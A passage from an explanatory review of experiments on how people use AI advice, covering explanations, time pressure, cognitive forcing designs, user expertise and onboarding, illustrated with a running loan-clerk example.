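That summary appears in their next meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, dated October 2026. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The results are similar to the earlier ones, with g = 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone.

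In this newer set, people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). This does not necessarily contradict the studies that found no benefit, because working alone is an undemanding comparison. Where the AI is better than the person, anything that makes people accept its output more often will increase the gain. The paper reports no such benefit of explanations when the comparison is with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. It also compares different experiments with each other, and those with explanations may have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for testing many factors, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments. They may also have missed errors by the agents, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

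To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's output and an explanation with people who see only the output. According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues made this comparison for feature-based and rule-based explanations and found that these explanations often did not improve decisions.

The 2026 analysis found one factor associated with better results by both standards, which was giving the person and the AI different parts of the task. The clerk did this when she took over the seasonal workers' applications, and she didn't need an explanation of any single output to do it.

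### Checking an answer without understanding the system

A person who sees a path run through a wall can tell that the answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that she understands the AI, which would mean predicting its outputs or errors on mazes she hasn't seen. In the maze experiments, participants could not have predicted the AI's errors from the size of the task, because the researchers had spread those errors over short, medium and long paths to keep participants from noticing a pattern. The explanations still reduced participants' errors, so people can make better decisions without knowing where the system fails.

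Conversely, a clerk who knows the points table by heart can check her understanding by predicting the next ten outputs, but her joint accuracy may stay at 82 per cent. Fok and Weld accept that explaining the system's reasoning can help people find faults in it or judge how it will behave in new conditions.

How much an accuracy gain shows about a user's understanding depends on the comparison. If the clerk does better with the model than alone, she may just be accepting its outputs. If she also beats the model, by more than chance would explain, she must be rejecting wrong outputs much more readily than right ones. She could be doing this because she knows the model's error boundary, but she could also be relying on her own knowledge of lending, a confidence score or an explanation that she can check.

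Bansal and colleagues' game with Marvin, the assembly-line assistant, ruled out other ways of deciding when to override it, so players who learned when to do so must have used what they knew of its errors. An experiment with loan decisions could come closer to isolating this knowledge by withdrawing the explanation for a new set of applications. If the share of wrong outputs the clerk rejected then fell from 60 per cent back to 30, the explanation had been helping her check answers, and the bank would have to keep it on her screen.

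## Experiments on interface design and decision time

If a clerk needs an explanation to check the model's answers, she spends some extra time on every application. Researchers can measure this time exactly, because the computer records when a case appears and when the person submits an answer. It is much harder to tell what the person was doing in between.

### What a few extra seconds can mean

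If the clerk takes 12 seconds over an application when she sees only the output and 20 when she also sees a written rationale, she may have spent the extra eight seconds reading, since a paragraph takes longer to read than a coloured bar even if she learns nothing from it. She may have been checking, for instance by comparing the stated debts with a bank statement. She may have disagreed with the model and wavered without looking at anything new, or she may have stopped to answer a colleague. A short time is just as ambiguous. If she takes two seconds, she may have clicked without looking or seen at once that the case was easy.

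Decision time is therefore a good measure of how much an interface slows users down, but weak evidence that they are thinking more. To find out how users spent the extra time, researchers also have to look at their decisions. Users who check the AI's outputs should get better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Those who only read or waver may change their answers more often, but about equally for right and wrong outputs.

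### Longer reading and changed minds

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed both how long participants took and what they decided. The 283 participants looked at data on 15 university students, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw only the suggestion, while the others also saw how much each item in the data had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text.

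| Explanation (Spillner and colleagues) | Time for the final answer, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching when the AI disagreed, compared with no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (0.6 to 3.4) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times (2.0 to 21.7) |

The multiples are large, but half of all final answers took less than six seconds. People took 54 per cent as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who were shown this explanation and had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with the person's first answer in every one of these cases, so people had little reason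 to read on.

The two explanations that took longest also made people switch more often. Highlighting had no significant effect on switching, although it gave the same information. The last column of the table shows odds, so a factor of 6.5 would raise a 30 per cent chance of switching to about 74 per cent. That factor applies to people with no experience of AI; for those with experience, the estimates imply that the text raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.8.

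When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 48 per cent of cases where it was right and 34 per cent where it was wrong. Among people without AI experience who read the text, the figures were 77 and 73 per cent. The text persuaded this group to switch more often, but almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Final answers were correct 67 per cent of the time when they took more than 20 seconds and 75 per cent when they took less than two seconds. Hard cases and disagreements take longer, so this does not show that thinking for longer made people less accurate.

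The comparison between explanations is also weakened because the groups took part in two different rounds. The groups with no explanation and with highlighting took part in the first round, in which the researchers had set the AI's answers in advance. The groups with the bar chart and the text took part later, with a regression model and extra attention tests. These changes are unlikely to account for a fourfold difference in time, but they could have affected how often people switched, and those estimates are already very uncertain.

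### Working against the clock

Participants in that study could take as long as they liked. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people have to hurry. Participants prescribed medicine to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1 point, a less effective one scored half a point and a wrong one scored nothing. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to it, so people could check its reasoning against the rules. The AI would have averaged 0.70 points on its own.

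In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without timers. After working under time pressure, they kept answering quickly in the blocks without timers. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. With timers, the recommended time was 60 seconds per alien, but people could take longer.

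| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Score, no timer | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, timer | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice shown at once | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix of the three | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three forms of assistance did not differ significantly on any measure. With timers, people who saw the advice immediately were significantly faster than the other two groups but also accepted more bad advice. Their scores were nearly as good because the AI gave less than its best advice in only 40 per cent of cases. An increase of 15 percentage points in overreliance therefore affects 6 puzzles in 100, and some of those answers still earned half a point. The experiment could easily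 have failed to detect a loss that small.

Which design is better under time pressure depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. At the speeds in the table, people who see the advice immediately would give about 88 answers in an hour and score about 65 points, while people who decide before seeing it would give about 65 answers and score about 50 points. But the first group would also lose more points to mistakes, about 23 compared with about 16.

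A further analysis suggests that it may not be necessary to slow everyone down. Participants who accepted a lot of bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In the group with the random mix and a timer, these participants scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when the advice came at once and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. The other participants did about equally well either way and were faster with immediate advice. This was an exploratory comparison within one group, so it is more a reason to run a new experiment than a basis for designing a product.

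### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Puzzles about sick aliens allow tight control, but participants can't draw on years of professional experience to solve them. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathology experts on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The experts assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with the output of an image-recognition model. In each session, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

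The researchers measured reliance by how far the second estimate had moved towards the model's:

reliance = |second − first| / (|second − first| + |second − model|)

If an expert first says 20 per cent, the model says 40 and the expert then says 30, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a significant increase. The absolute values are harder to interpret because people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart. An expert who ignored the model and happened to say 25 the second time would still score 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25.

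Samples with less than 25 per cent tumour cells are unsuitable for one kind of genetic test, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the experts' estimates crossed this threshold. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 per cent, experts changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing a wrong output from the model. In 29 others, they corrected a mistake with the model's help. Since nobody repeated the task without the model, some changes in both directions may be ordinary variation between two attempts. Overall, the model still reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

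These overturned judgements were equally common with and without the countdown (19 each). The researchers conclude that time pressure made them more severe, because the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With so few cases and such varied errors, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 8.4-point gap could well be due to chance.

A wrong output can also do harm by confirming a mistake the user has already made. In a companion paper on the same task, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that experts whose first estimate was wrong followed the model more closely when its output resembled their mistake. Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect, although it increased reliance in general. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, agreement nearly halved the time people spent on the AI's suggestion.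 If people react the same way when they and the model share an error, that error is especially hard to catch.

### More time with nothing to check

Although hurrying may increase reliance on bad advice, giving people a reason to slow down does not always make them much more accurate. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing a text classifier's answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In one condition, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer as well as missing a bonus. They spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice, but their accuracy was largely unchanged.

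As in Johnson's experiment with the diseased creatures, higher stakes made people take longer to decide but did not improve their decisions. People can hardly do better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so extra care did little to help.

Too little time can still hurt decisions in such a task. In another condition, people earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. They took 20 seconds on average, leaving some of the time unused. Written explanations from ChatGPT had helped people accept right advice and keep their own right answers, but these gains disappeared under the time limit. Two participants wrote that they had relied heavily or entirely on the AI when their time was limited.

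### Designs that interrupt a quick decision

Designers can also slow people down through the interface itself. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision at the moment someone makes it, to get them to think it through. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time:

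- Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. When the AI was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates. The table compares the three forcing designs with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, one of which also warned people when the AI's confidence was low.

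| Result (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

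Forcing designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, but did not significantly reduce it when the measure also required the replacement to match (30 and 26 per cent). People who used them were still much worse at spotting the ingredient than people who had never seen the wrong advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, though only waiting imposes a fixed delay on every case.

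Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people caught many more of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 8 to 27 per cent, which should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the other questions, where the AI was right, fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. People who are made to think for themselves will also reject some good advice.

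Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the better forcing designs work, the less people like them. Participants rated these designs as significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were small and not significant. People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy demanding mental work, gave the forcing designs significantly lower ratings for both trust and willingness to use.

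These same people seemed to benefit most, so the researchers warned that forcing could widen the gap between those who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't. However, the evidence that forcing helps one group more is rather weak. On questions where the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2 to 11 per cent in the high group and from 3 to 6 per cent in the low group, and only the first increase was significant. But the share of answers with the correct ingredient rose significantly and by similar amounts in both groups, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent.

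### Six interfaces for meals with diabetes

A later comparison tested more designs, with far fewer people for each. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Each person answered every question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additions, such as a text, a picture, the AI's confidence or questions about its suggestion. Eighteen people saw each addition.

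When the AI was wrong, its suggestions led people to change 94 of 203 initially right answers to wrong ones. When it was right, people corrected 200 of 481 wrong answers but abandoned 62 right ones. Overall, the share of right answers rose from 65 to 68 per cent, although the AI alone was right about 78 per cent of the time.

The confidence score significantly improved accuracy (p = .004), but the questions meant to make people reflect did not (p = .30). The paper is inconsistent about whether the text or the picture helped, leaving it unclear which is better. Its summary also lists a chart of past performance as a significant improvement, although the reported p-value is .092. The confidence result is itself uncertain because the score always appeared on the third look at a question, and people may have improved by thinking again. A significant result for one design and not for another also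 doesn't show that the first works better. That would require a direct comparison, which with 18 people per design would detect only very large differences.

### When seven seconds pay for themselves

A bank or hospital choosing among these designs has to weigh the time against the errors avoided. If a design adds 7 seconds to each case, 1,000 cases take an extra 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours. The number of errors it must prevent to justify this is

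errors to prevent = (extra seconds per case × number of cases) / cost of one error in seconds

where the cost of an error is expressed as the working time that would be worth as much.

| One error costs as much as | Errors to prevent in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes of work | 58 |
| 15 minutes of work | 8 |
| 2 hours of work | 1 |
| 40 hours of work | 0.05 |

Preventing one error in several thousand cases could justify the extra decision time if the error is a bad loan or the wrong treatment for a patient. The design would have to lower the error rate by almost 6 percentage points if the error is a mislabelled photograph that someone can correct in two minutes.

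A forcing design should be judged by the number of errors it prevents minus the number it causes. The clerk's model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 applications. If the design reduced her acceptance of wrong outputs by 16 percentage points, as in the experiment with meals, it would prevent 32 errors. If it also made her reject another 3 per cent of the 800 right outputs, it would cause 24 new ones, leaving a net gain of 8. If each error adds 15 minutes of work, this would save two hours, exactly the time the design takes. At 4 per cent, the net gain would be zero, and any time spent on the design would be wasted.

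The bank could use the same delay much more efficiently by applying it only to seasonal workers, who submit 250 of the 1,000 applications but account for 150 of the model's 200 errors. The seven-second delays would then total 29 minutes instead of nearly two hours, and the clerk would have fewer chances to reject a correct output by mistake. To do this, the bank has to know which applications the model tends to get wrong.

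### Slowing people down and teaching them

The bank could delay the seasonal workers' applications without telling the clerk why. If she knows that these workers usually repay, she may use the time to apply that knowledge, but she learns nothing about the model from the delay itself. A note explaining that the model underrates people who change employer every year might take just as long to read, but she could still use that information after the note or the delay was removed.

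None of the forcing experiments tested what people could do once the design was withdrawn. Most of these studies also gave people little chance to learn where the AI failed. Spillner and colleagues, Swaroop and colleagues, and Haduong and Smith withheld the correct answers during the main task, whereas the players who worked with Marvin learned its errors by seeing what they gained or lost from each decision. In the alien experiment, people kept the habit of working fast after the timers were removed.

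In *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a display that explained how an AI agent played a larger form of noughts and crosses. The developers had revised one version by imagining a cautious user who wants full information before acting, a type of user designers often overlook. Their changes included adding the exact chances of winning and losing for each square and a list of the agent's five highest-rated moves.

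The 69 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched three games. The researchers scored their written comments against a list of correct and incorrect statements about the agent, weighted by the agent's developer. The average score was 129 with the revised display and 109 with the original. The reported p-value of .049 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .10. Women's average rose from 99 to 128, which was significant by a two-sided test, while the smaller improvement among men was not. Part of the gain may reflect information shown on the screen, because participants earned points for saying that the agent picks squares with high scores, and the new list displayed those scores.

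With the redesign, people gave better descriptions but did not predict the agent's next move any better, as with the tank-playing agent that Anderson and colleagues studied. Average prediction error was slightly higher with the revised display (0.126 compared with 0.113, p = .09), although participants who used it referred to the explanations somewhat more often.

The list of top moves helps to explain why. When participants made each prediction, the list showed the agent's ratings of the squares from before its previous move, and the opponent had moved since. In one case the agent's next choice was not on the list, and only 8 of the 35 people with the list predicted it, compared with 20 of the 34 without it. Those with the list could correctly say that the agent chooses highly rated squares, but they could not work out how it would rate them once the board had changed.

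## Comparisons of users by training and domain knowledge

A loan officer with twenty years' experience might use the clerk's screen quite differently from an online worker who has never lent anyone money. So might a data scientist who has never met a borrower, or a new clerk who has just spent an hour learning which applications the model tends to get wrong. People call all three "experts", but the officer knows the domain, the data scientist knows machine learning, and the new clerk has trained on this particular system. A result about one may not hold for the others.

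### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) tested the same explanations on two tasks that differ in how much ordinary people know about them. In one, 782 participants judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 judged whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about the first subject.

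Each participant worked through 32 cases, answering before and after seeing the model's prediction. A control group saw only the prediction, and the other groups also saw one of four types of explanation. Feature importance shows how much each feature matters to the model in general, while feature contribution shows how each feature affected the prediction in a particular case. The other two types were similar past cases and counterfactuals.

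Wang and Yin wanted explanations to improve people's understanding of the model, help them notice when it was uncertain, and make them trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports that many of the explanations did none of these things on the forest task. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of these aims, but counterfactuals did not seem to help people match their trust to the model's correctness. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports that a 2022 follow-up by Wang and Yin found the same advantage for feature contributions in predicting reoffending, whether the model was simple or complex.

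This experiment compared two tasks, not two groups of people who differed in knowledge, so it does not show that people need domain knowledge to use an explanation, though that is plausible. The tasks also differed in their data and features, and any of these differences could have affected the results. The pilot measured how much people thought they knew. Most people have opinions about why criminals reoffend, but these may be wrong. Comparing foresters with lay people on the same forest task would test the effect of domain knowledge more directly.

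### Clinicians and a model that looked at bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

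Each clinician was asked to judge two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations as well, which were heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

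| Help from the AI (Jabbour and colleagues) | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased predictions was about four times the benefit from the standard ones. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. The experiment found no clear benefit, but it did not rule out a moderate one. Even a benefit at the top of the interval would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

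This result counts against the idea that domain knowledge protects people, because the heatmaps contained a clue that clinicians were well placed to use. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a summary from the researchers' own university, the University of Michigan, reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, which any physician knows is not a sign of pneumonia.

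A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not why. To recognise the error, a clinician has to work out that a bright patch over the bones means the model is using bone density, that bone density is a clue to age, and that the model has therefore learned a shortcut. In the university's summary, Jabbour similarly notes that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating. The physician who spotted the asthma problem in the pneumonia model had an easier task because that model listed asthma by name with its effect on the risk. The heatmap experiment included only clinicians, so it can't show whether people without medical training would have done even worse.

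### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues varied whether the model was biased, but an explanation can itself be right or wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) considered both in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The researchers chose people who knew enough not to depend entirely on the AI but were still likely to pay attention to it.

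Each participant looked at 80 X-rays. The AI suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia, and was right 70 per cent of the time. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. They saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7.

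The researchers split the explanations at the middle of these ratings, which gives four situations. The table shows one of their examples for each.

| Kayser and colleagues | AI's finding is wrong | AI's finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation has a low rating | A collapsed area of lung that is not there; poor explanations help clinicians notice | Inhaled material in the lungs; poor explanations put clinicians off the right answer |
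| Explanation has a high rating | Bleeding in the lungs that is not there; good explanations win clinicians over | Pneumonia; good explanations support the right answer |

In the bottom left cell, the explanation is correct but the finding it supports is wrong. For example, a text can correctly describe the size and position of a shadow on the X-ray while the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Doctors who check the description will find it accurate and may not go on to check the conclusion.

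Averaged over all cases, the four displays led to about the same accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and heatmap together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the heatmap alone. These losses don't show in the average because the AI was wrong in only 30 per cent of cases. A 7.3-point loss on those cases lowers overall accuracy by 2.2 points, which a gain of about 3 points on the other 70 per cent would cancel. The risk of agreeing with a wrong finding was greatest when it came with a highly rated text, which made people about 10 points more likely to agree than if they had seen no explanation.

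Combining text with a heatmap raised accuracy when a right finding came with a good explanation or a wrong finding came with a poor one. The gain over no explanation was 6.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 4.3 according to another. When a right finding came with a poor explanation or a wrong finding with a good one, accuracy with a heatmap was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. Participants were evidently using the clinical content of what they saw, which takes training. They did this much less with text alone, which they tended to accept whether it was good or bad.

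Participants with medical training also misjudged the explanations. On average, they ranked the model with text explanations highest and the one with heatmaps lowest. They thought the heatmap model was 17 per cent less accurate than the text model, although both used the same image classifier.

Several of these differences only just passed the usual 5 per cent threshold in a study with many comparisons, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any one figure. The good and poor explanations were real outputs for different X-rays, and the X-rays with poor explanations may have been harder to read in other ways. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between images, but writing a good and a poor explanation for the same image would have been a stricter test. Newer language models write more fluently than this one, and it would take another experiment to find out whether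 doctors rely even more on the newer models' explanations.

### How expertise can help and hurt

Domain expertise seems to have two effects in these results. Experts can check an output by reaching their own conclusion from the case and comparing the two. But they also know many possible reasons for a conclusion, and can read these into an explanation that does not contain them.

The loan model rejects an application, and its written rationale mentions a large loan and a recent job. An experienced officer may know that people who have just changed jobs sometimes lose the new one within months. She supplies this reason herself and accepts the rejection as sensible, although the model contains no information about why job changes matter. If she also knows that this applicant picks fruit every summer and has repaid three earlier loans, she has grounds for overruling the same output. A newcomer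 would think of neither the reason to accept the rejection nor the reasons to overrule it.

Having independent grounds for judging an output should help experts reject wrong outputs even without an explanation. If experts also read their own beliefs into explanations, they should agree more often when an explanation mentions something they already consider important, whether the output is right or wrong. An experiment that separates these two effects needs both right and wrong outputs, explanations that vary in how well they fit people's beliefs, and participants with different amounts of knowledge doing the same task.

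The experiments by Chen, Feng and colleagues come closest to testing how domain knowledge affects agreement with a model. Participants agreed with the model less when they could use their own intuitions, as we would expect if those intuitions gave them independent grounds for judging it. They agreed more when an explanation matched their beliefs, which suggests that they read those beliefs into the explanation. However, the participants had only everyday intuitions and no professional training, and agreeing less often helps only when the model is wrong.

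Han and colleagues' study of speech translation compared people with different knowledge on the same passages, and fluent French speakers scored highest. They could understand the original speech, so they could check the translation against it. But knowledge of French was not randomly assigned, so the fluent speakers may have differed from the others in other ways.

The clinical studies provide stronger evidence on wrong outputs but have no comparison group without medical training. According to Kayser and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not experts in the task. The title of the 2023 paper states that this result concerned correct advice, so it can't show whether the same physicians would have resisted a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis.

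### Data scientists and their own tools

Knowledge of machine learning does not ensure that people read explanations correctly. In a 2020 study by Kaur and co-authors, data scientists, who use interpretability tools such as SHAP in their work, misread the tools' output and trusted it too much.

Suppose the bank replaces the points table with a neural network, and SHAP shows a bar of −5 for an applicant's single year in the job. The bar represents how far this value moved the prediction from the average. It doesn't mean that another year would add 5 points, or any other particular amount. A data scientist who thinks it does will give a wrong answer when the clerk's manager asks what would happen after another year, and her familiarity with the tool may make her more confident in that answer.

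The study by Kaur and co-authors was largely observational, so it does not show that data scientists do worse than anyone else. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with experience of AI were less easily swayed by a written explanation, which helps when the AI's suggestion is wrong but is a drawback when it is right.

Knowing machine learning and knowing the domain may be most useful together. A data scientist who sees a heatmap over the bones may immediately suspect a shortcut, because she knows that networks learn them, but she may not know whether bones matter in pneumonia. A physician knows that they don't, but may not realise that a network would use them. Neither the clinical studies nor the one on data scientists tested physicians and data scientists in pairs.

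### People who enjoy hard thinking

Comparisons between trained and untrained people can also mislead because the two groups may differ in temperament. People with a high need for cognition, the trait Buçinca and colleagues measured, may be more likely to study statistics, and may read explanations more carefully regardless of their training.

Cau and Spano tested for such a difference with 288 people, most of whom knew little about lending. Participants decided whether to approve real loan applications. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and was right on 83 per cent of its test data. Participants judged eight practice cases with feedback, then eight more without feedback. The AI was wrong on three of the second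 eight.

Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were not significantly more accurate than those with a low need (p = .78), nor did they find the task significantly easier (p = .47). Their odds of making a correct decision were an estimated 1.03 times those of the low group (approximate 95 per cent interval 0.85 to 1.25). If the low group were right 60 per cent of the time, the high group would be right between 56 and 65 per cent of the time. A large difference is therefore unlikely on this task, but the study could have missed a small one.

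The researchers had also expected people with a low need for cognition to look at the AI's prediction and confidence before its explanation. But both groups said that the applicant's details had mattered most to them, then the explanation, then the information about the AI. Earlier results on this trait are also hard to reconcile. Cau and Spano describe a 2019 study by Millecamp and co-authors in which explanations of music recommendations raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition and lowered it among people with a high need. A follow-up by Millecamp's group found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived explanations.

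The type of explanation may have mattered more than the trait, but the evidence is weak. According to the paper's abstract, counterfactuals improved accuracy, but in the planned analysis their effect (p = .015) missed the researchers' preset threshold of .01. A later exploratory analysis found a clearer benefit (p = .0015). Its estimates suggest that nearly all of the benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong, which is when users most need help, but there were only three such cases.

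The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people followed a prediction were more than three times as high when the AI's confidence was high. Yet in the eight main cases, the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence predictions and three of the four low-confidence ones. An experienced loan officer would have had their own knowledge of lending to rely on besides the confidence score.

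### Teaching people where the model is weak

Researchers can randomly assign people to receive training on a particular system, often called onboarding, but they can't randomly assign domain expertise such as a physician's. Cai and co-authors (2019) studied what pathologists wanted to know before working with an AI assistant. Their study inspired the "human-AI card", which is part of the method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The card lists the system's inputs and outputs, its training data, what its developers trained it to do, and how accurate it and people are.

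The rest of the training teaches people regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which they should change how they use the AI. Mozannar and colleagues had tried a version of this in 2022 in which participants looked at examples and described the regions themselves. Only half of them did so accurately. Those who did made better decisions, which suggests that the knowledge was useful, although people who are good at spotting patterns may also be better at the task. For the new method, a computer finds and describes the regions:

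1. The researchers record how people answer without the AI and, separately, when they choose to use its answer.
2. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. For pictures they used CLIP, which also places a written description close to the pictures it fits.
3. An algorithm searches for a centre and a radius in this space. Within that radius, a single rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore it", should prevent as many errors as possible. Limits on the size of a region keep it from covering a handful of cases or nearly everything.
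4. The algorithm adds the region to its list if the rule prevents enough errors, then looks for another.

The number of errors a rule prevents depends on the person as well as the model:

gain = errors with present habits − errors if the user follows the rule

If the clerk accepts every output, she makes 15 errors on the 25 seasonal workers. If she ignores the model and decides these cases herself, she makes 5, so the rule's gain is 10. A second clerk who would get only 8 of the 25 right on her own would make 17 errors, and the gain would be −2. The algorithm would not add the region for the second clerk, even though the model is just as weak there.

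People need a description to make use of a region in a space of numbers, so a language model drafts one from short texts about 15 cases inside the region and 5 outside it. The algorithm finds the outside case that fits the description best and the inside case that fits it worst, and adds both to the examples. The model then revises the description. In one example, the region consisted of night-time pictures of highways without cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the empty road, because captions seldom mention what is absent. After the algorithm found a picture of a busy city street at night, the descriptions began to include the lack of traffic.

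Each lesson starts with a case from the region. The user answers it, using the AI's answer if she wants, and learns who was right. She then reads the description and the rule, sees how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and can browse more examples. At the end, she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested onboarding with online participants who had to say whether blurred pictures of roads contained a traffic light. The AI, a 2015 object detection network called Faster R-CNN, was right on 78 per cent of the pictures, compared with 72 per cent for people alone. People working with the AI were 5.2 per cent more accurate with onboarding than without it, a significant difference.

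The lessons combine rules with practice and feedback, so this comparison can't show how much the rules contributed. Their contribution is somewhat in doubt because the algorithm was poor at recovering regions that the researchers had planted in simulated data. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 for the road pictures and 0.17 at best on other data. Its rules can still prevent errors if they cover some of the right cases, but a user who learns them may get only a rough idea of the real error boundary.

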